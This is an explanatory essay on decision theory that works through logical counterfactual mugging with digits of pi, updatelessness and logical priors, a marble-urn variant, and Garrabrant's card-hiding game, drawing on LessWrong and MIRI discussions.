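In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin toss with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads, and the other rules stay the same. Omega has found out that the digit is 8, so it asks you for $100. Nesov called this *logical counterfactual mugging*.

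If you can't work out the digit, you have no more reason to expect an even one than an odd one, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth couldn't have been different. In a deterministic world, the coin couldn't have landed differently either.

*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (Leong, 2020) describes a remaining difference between the toss and the digit. Given what you know about the toss, you can describe a consistent world in which the coin lands heads, but a world in which the digit is odd contains a contradiction, even if you lack the computing power to find it.

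So the one half can't refer to a time when the digit could have been odd or even. It can describe your own uncertainty, since you might accept a bet on either parity at slightly better than even odds. But ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because, as *Embedded Agency* notes, it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic should then be certain of the digit too, but people who haven't computed it aren't. Researchers call this kind of ignorance *logical uncertainty*, and a theory of it would need different rules.

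Nesov also suggested treating the digit's position as random. Omega could have asked about the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and then you would have been eligible for the prize. About half of the computed digits of pi are even, so if Omega picked the position without regard to the digit, one half is the share of positions at which it would have asked you for money.

This depends on how Omega picked the position. A commenter pointed out that Omega could choose a digit it already knew to be even, and so reliably take your $100. Nesov replied that Omega isn't trying to win and would have run the game whatever the digit was. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), a reader proposed that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to check for an odd digit or an even one. That guarantees fair odds, but makes the problem depend on a physical coin again.

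### An agent that can compute the digit

Thinking harder can reveal a digit of pi, but not how a hidden coin landed. This causes a problem for agents that become better at mathematics. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cousin_it compared two agents. The weaker agent can't compute the digit and should pay. To the stronger agent, the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, so it seems that it should refuse. But if the weaker agent had to write the stronger one, it would make it pay.

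A commenter under Dai's post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) spelled out the argument:

1. A good decision theory does whatever it would have committed to doing.
2. An AI can commit itself by writing a successor program.
3. Suppose the AI can't compute the digit but its successor can, and the AI receives the successor's winnings.
4. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked.
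5. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 on an odd digit and loses $100 on an even one.
6. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half accepts the bet, so its successor should pay even after computing the digit.

Nesov objected that the AI could write a successor whose choice depends on the digit. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so a successor that pays only if it is odd is the same as one that always refuses.

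The conclusion is hard to accept if the fact is simple enough. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* asks whether you should still care about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after you have calculated that it is 4. Dai raised the same worry about how much knowledge to set aside. In his example, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Because the millionth digit of pi is odd, the paperclip agent controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staples agent would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent asks for control because both agents would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit.

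This is the two-person coin-flip game with a digit as the coin. While the digit is unknown, a swap gives each agent a one-half chance of 10²⁰ of what it wants, instead of a one-half chance of 10¹⁰. Once the digit is known, the agent in control gains nothing by giving up control. Nesov first thought that this agent should keep control, since both agents could compute the digit and use it in their reasoning. After Dai asked what the agent would have wanted before it had the computing power, Nesov admitted to no longer knowing the right answer.

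An agent can't solve the problem by ignoring mathematics altogether. Suppose someone offers the bet in step 5 with no prediction involved and lets you compute the digit first. Accepting without computing the digit is worth $4,950, but computing it and accepting only if it is odd is worth $5,000. The goal in the workshop notes is therefore an agent that computes the digit for an ordinary bet but still pays in the mugging.

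The notes propose a *logical prior*, which spreads weight over several mathematical theories, including false ones. One theory might contain the usual axioms plus "the billionth digit is even", and another the same axioms plus "the billionth digit is odd". For each program it could run, the agent samples proofs within each theory about the program's payoff, then runs the program with the best average payoff. Because the agent chooses a whole program, it can pick one that computes the digit when this helps. The notes report that the method handles both cases, given a suitable prior, but leave open whether the right theory should work this way.

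In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, explained why the general problem is so difficult. An agent facing coin flips can work out a complete policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. When the uncertainty is about mathematics, the later selves know more than the agent did when it made the plan. It can't list every theorem they might prove and say what to do about each one, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand.

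You could instead let an agent ignore a fact only for a while. *In defense of open-minded UDT* suggests that if Omega returned every week because of one old digit, paying forever might feel even stranger than it would for one old toss. The post considers a requirement called *eventual learning*, under which an agent must sooner or later take every observation into account. Such an agent would eventually stop paying for the old digit but could keep paying when Omega tosses new coins. However, its earlier self could have an incentive to rewrite it so that it never stops.

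### What Omega predicts when the digit is odd

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done if it had been even. It could do this in two ways:

- **Change only the message.** Omega works out how you would respond to being told that the digit is even.
- **Change the arithmetic too.** Omega also alters its model of you so that your own calculation of the digit comes out even.

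Both methods give the same forecast for someone who can't compute the digit, but someone who can compute it can exploit the method that changes only the message. When you are told that the digit is even, you check, and you refuse to pay if it is. If it is odd, you know that you are only part of a forecast, because Omega wouldn't lie to you in reality, so you pay. You then get $10,000 whenever the digit is odd and never lose $100, which is worth $5,000 on average across many digits.

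Nesov closed the loophole by having Omega change the arithmetic. Suppose your program is "if the digit is odd, pay". Omega replaces the test "is the digit odd?" with "false", sees that the altered program doesn't pay, and gives you nothing. Nesov pointed out that this doesn't create a contradiction, since the altered program is still a valid program. This avoids the collapse that jessicata warns about, but Omega is now predicting a different program from yours.

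Dai objected that there is no objective way to make such a change. If Omega asked what you would do if 0 were odd, the answer would depend on how someone had written Omega. Nesov thought a digit of pi was easier to change, because everything you know about it comes from one calculation. Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. If you multiply column by column, you get 38, but if you add 13 three times, you still get 39 because you never use 3 × 3.

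*Doubts about Updatelessness* takes this objection further. An advanced agent might calculate the digit by many methods, some of them disguised, and Omega would have to find and change them all. Two agents that behave identically in reality could then receive different prizes, because Omega's change affects one agent's calculation but misses the other's. According to the post, this is unfair because the prize depends on how an agent thinks instead of what it does.

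Dai found a reason for a strong agent to pay that doesn't involve caring about impossible worlds. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by running an altered copy of you. If you calculate that the digit is even, it may be even, or you may be the altered copy. You can't tell which, so you should act as if you didn't know the digit. This is like the argument that you may be Omega's simulation, except that you have to doubt your own arithmetic as well as what Omega tells you.

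Leong used the message-only method to extend the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to logical uncertainty. Omega predicts what you would do if you were told the opposite parity, and the payoffs are the same as with a coin, so always paying still beats never paying. The digit has to be too hard for you to compute, because otherwise you could pay only when the message was false and collect $10,000 for free, like someone who can tell when a coin toss is imagined.

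### A marble that was in the urn all along

Non-mathematical facts can also have been settled long ago. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, by the LessWrong user MBlume (July 2009), describes a mugging based on an urn that holds one marble, either red or blue. If the marble is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided you would have given up 1,000 units if it were blue. Omega sees that the marble is blue and asks you to give up the 1,000 units.

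You have been investigating the marble's colour for years, and your estimates have gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega now shows you a chart of the prices. Which probability should you use?

The question matters because the stakes are equal. If h is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth 1,000h − 1,000(1 − h), so you should pay only if h is above one half. Suppose your estimate of h was once 30%, later 60% and most recently 45%, and the market probability is 70%. Paying is then worth −400, 200, −100 or 400 units, depending on which probability you use. With Nesov's original stakes, you should pay at all four probabilities.

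One commenter thought you should obviously use your current probability. But Omega has just told you that the marble is blue, so your current probability of red is zero, and using it means refusing. Nesov replied that the question calls for an unfamiliar kind of probability, one that leaves out some of what you now know. He compared it to the problem of hindsight bias in legal practice. For instance, a jury deciding whether an accident was foreseeable has to set aside the fact that it happened.

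*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example that helps show how much to set aside. Omega asks for $1 on tails and offers $2 on heads. Before the game, you can look at a hint that reads "heads" or "tails" with equal probability and is right 75% of the time.

- Pay whatever the hint says: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50
- Pay only if the hint says "heads": 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

You therefore do better to follow the hint, but only if Omega keeps it the same when working out what you would have done on tails. If Omega instead imagines a new hint, of the kind that usually comes with tails, then on heads it will usually imagine you seeing "tails" and refusing. Following the hint is then worth only $0.125, and you would do better to ignore it.

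In the urn case, if Omega imagines a blue marble but leaves your research and the market as they are, you should use all of that evidence and set aside only Omega's report of the colour. If Omega also imagines how the research and the market would have gone with a blue marble, you should use the probability you had before you had any of this evidence. MBlume doesn't specify which of these Omega does, so we can't tell which probability to use.

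### Keeping a card secret

Garrabrant published a card game in 2018 that creates the same conflict without a stranger offering a deal. *Embedded Agency* describes it with two players, Alice and Bob. If you take Alice's part, the rules are:

1. You draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low.
2. You may show it to Bob.
3. Bob states a probability, p, that the card is high.
4. You lose p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

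You play only once. Bob is in another room, so he can't read your face, but he is very good at working out what you would do with each card. His best strategy is to state the probability he actually believes. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that the card is high and states a probability of p, his expected loss is 0.3p² + 0.7(1 − p)², which is smallest when p is 0.7. You want him to state as low a probability as possible.

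| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If you always hide your card, Bob learns nothing and states one half, so you lose 0.5² = $0.25. If you would show a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so he states 1 and you lose $1 when you hide a high card. Before the deal, the best policy is to always hide. Even showing a low card only half the time raises your average loss to about $0.33.

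Suppose you have drawn a low card. If you show it, Bob states 0 and you lose nothing, which is the best possible result. If you hide it, you lose $0.25. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore show the card, while an updateless agent hides it.

The conflict depends on squaring p. If Bob forecasts your policy correctly, the probabilities he states for the two cards average one half under any policy. If you lost p dollars instead of p², every policy would therefore cost $0.50 on average, and you would have no reason to commit to hiding. With the square, revealing still costs $0.50 on average, because Bob states 0 for one card and 1 for the other, but hiding costs only $0.25, because he states one half for both.

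### How closely the card game matches the mugging

*Embedded Agency* states that the card game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Showing the low card corresponds to refusing to pay.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| You face the costly choice when | The coin lands tails | You draw a low card |
| The choice that costs you money | Pay $100 | Hide the card and lose $0.25 |
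| The choice that costs you nothing | Refuse | Show the card |
| What being willing to bear the cost gains you otherwise | $10,000 on heads | $0.75 with a high card |
| Average gain beforehand | $4,950 | $0.25 |

Let a be 1 if you would hide a low card and 0 if you would show it, and assume you always hide a high one. Your average result is 0.5 × (−0.25a) + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.75a), or −0.50 + 0.25a. As in the mugging, a appears in both terms, and seeing the low card removes the second term, where being willing to hide it helps you.

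The card game requires a more accurate predictor. In the mugging, the predictor only has to be right 50.5% of the time for paying to be the better policy. Suppose Bob is right about you with probability q and always trusts his forecast. Hiding then costs q × $0.25 + (1 − q) × $1 on average, and showing only low cards costs half of q × $1 + (1 − q) × $0.25. Hiding is better only if q is above 7/9, or about 78%. The threshold is higher because the gain from hiding is only three times its cost, and someone who hides a low card when Bob expected them to show it loses a full dollar.

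Unequal odds matter less here than in the mugging. If the chance of a high card is c, always hiding the card costs c² dollars on average, while showing only low cards costs c dollars. Hiding is therefore better however rare high cards are. If the chance of a high card is 1%, hiding a low card costs only a hundredth of a cent, because Bob already expects the card to be low. In the mugging, the price stays at $100 however unlikely heads is, so paying is a bad policy if heads is unlikely enough.

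The card game also makes the problem less artificial. Someone who refuses to pay Omega may suspect a trick or wonder why anyone would make such an offer. Bob offers you nothing and only wants to guess well. The problem arises because you want to keep a high card secret, which you can do only if you are also willing to hide a low one. A company that answers reporters' questions about takeovers faces a similar difficulty. If it denies every false rumour, saying "no comment" confirms the rumour. To keep real negotiations secret, it also has to say "no comment" when a denial would be true and useful.

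The company has an ordinary reason to do this, because reporters will ask again. In the card game, you never meet Bob again, so your only reason to hide a low card is that he, like Omega, can predict your policy. Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author, suggested in a comment under Leong's 2020 post that the game would meet fewer objections because it resembles real poker. Leong replied that in a single round you have no real reason to hide a low card unless you think your opponent is a powerful predictor.

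Demski's comment also explains how to add logical uncertainty to the game. A computer deals the card using a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but follows from a calculation, and neither player can predict it. The card is then as fixed as a digit of pi. Bob only has to know what you would do if you drew a low card, so he doesn't have to imagine that the calculation had a different result. He also doesn't know your card when you make your choice, so hiding it can still keep it secret. But your own earlier uncertainty matters too, because if you could have computed beforehand that you would draw a low card, you would never have wanted to commit to hiding it.
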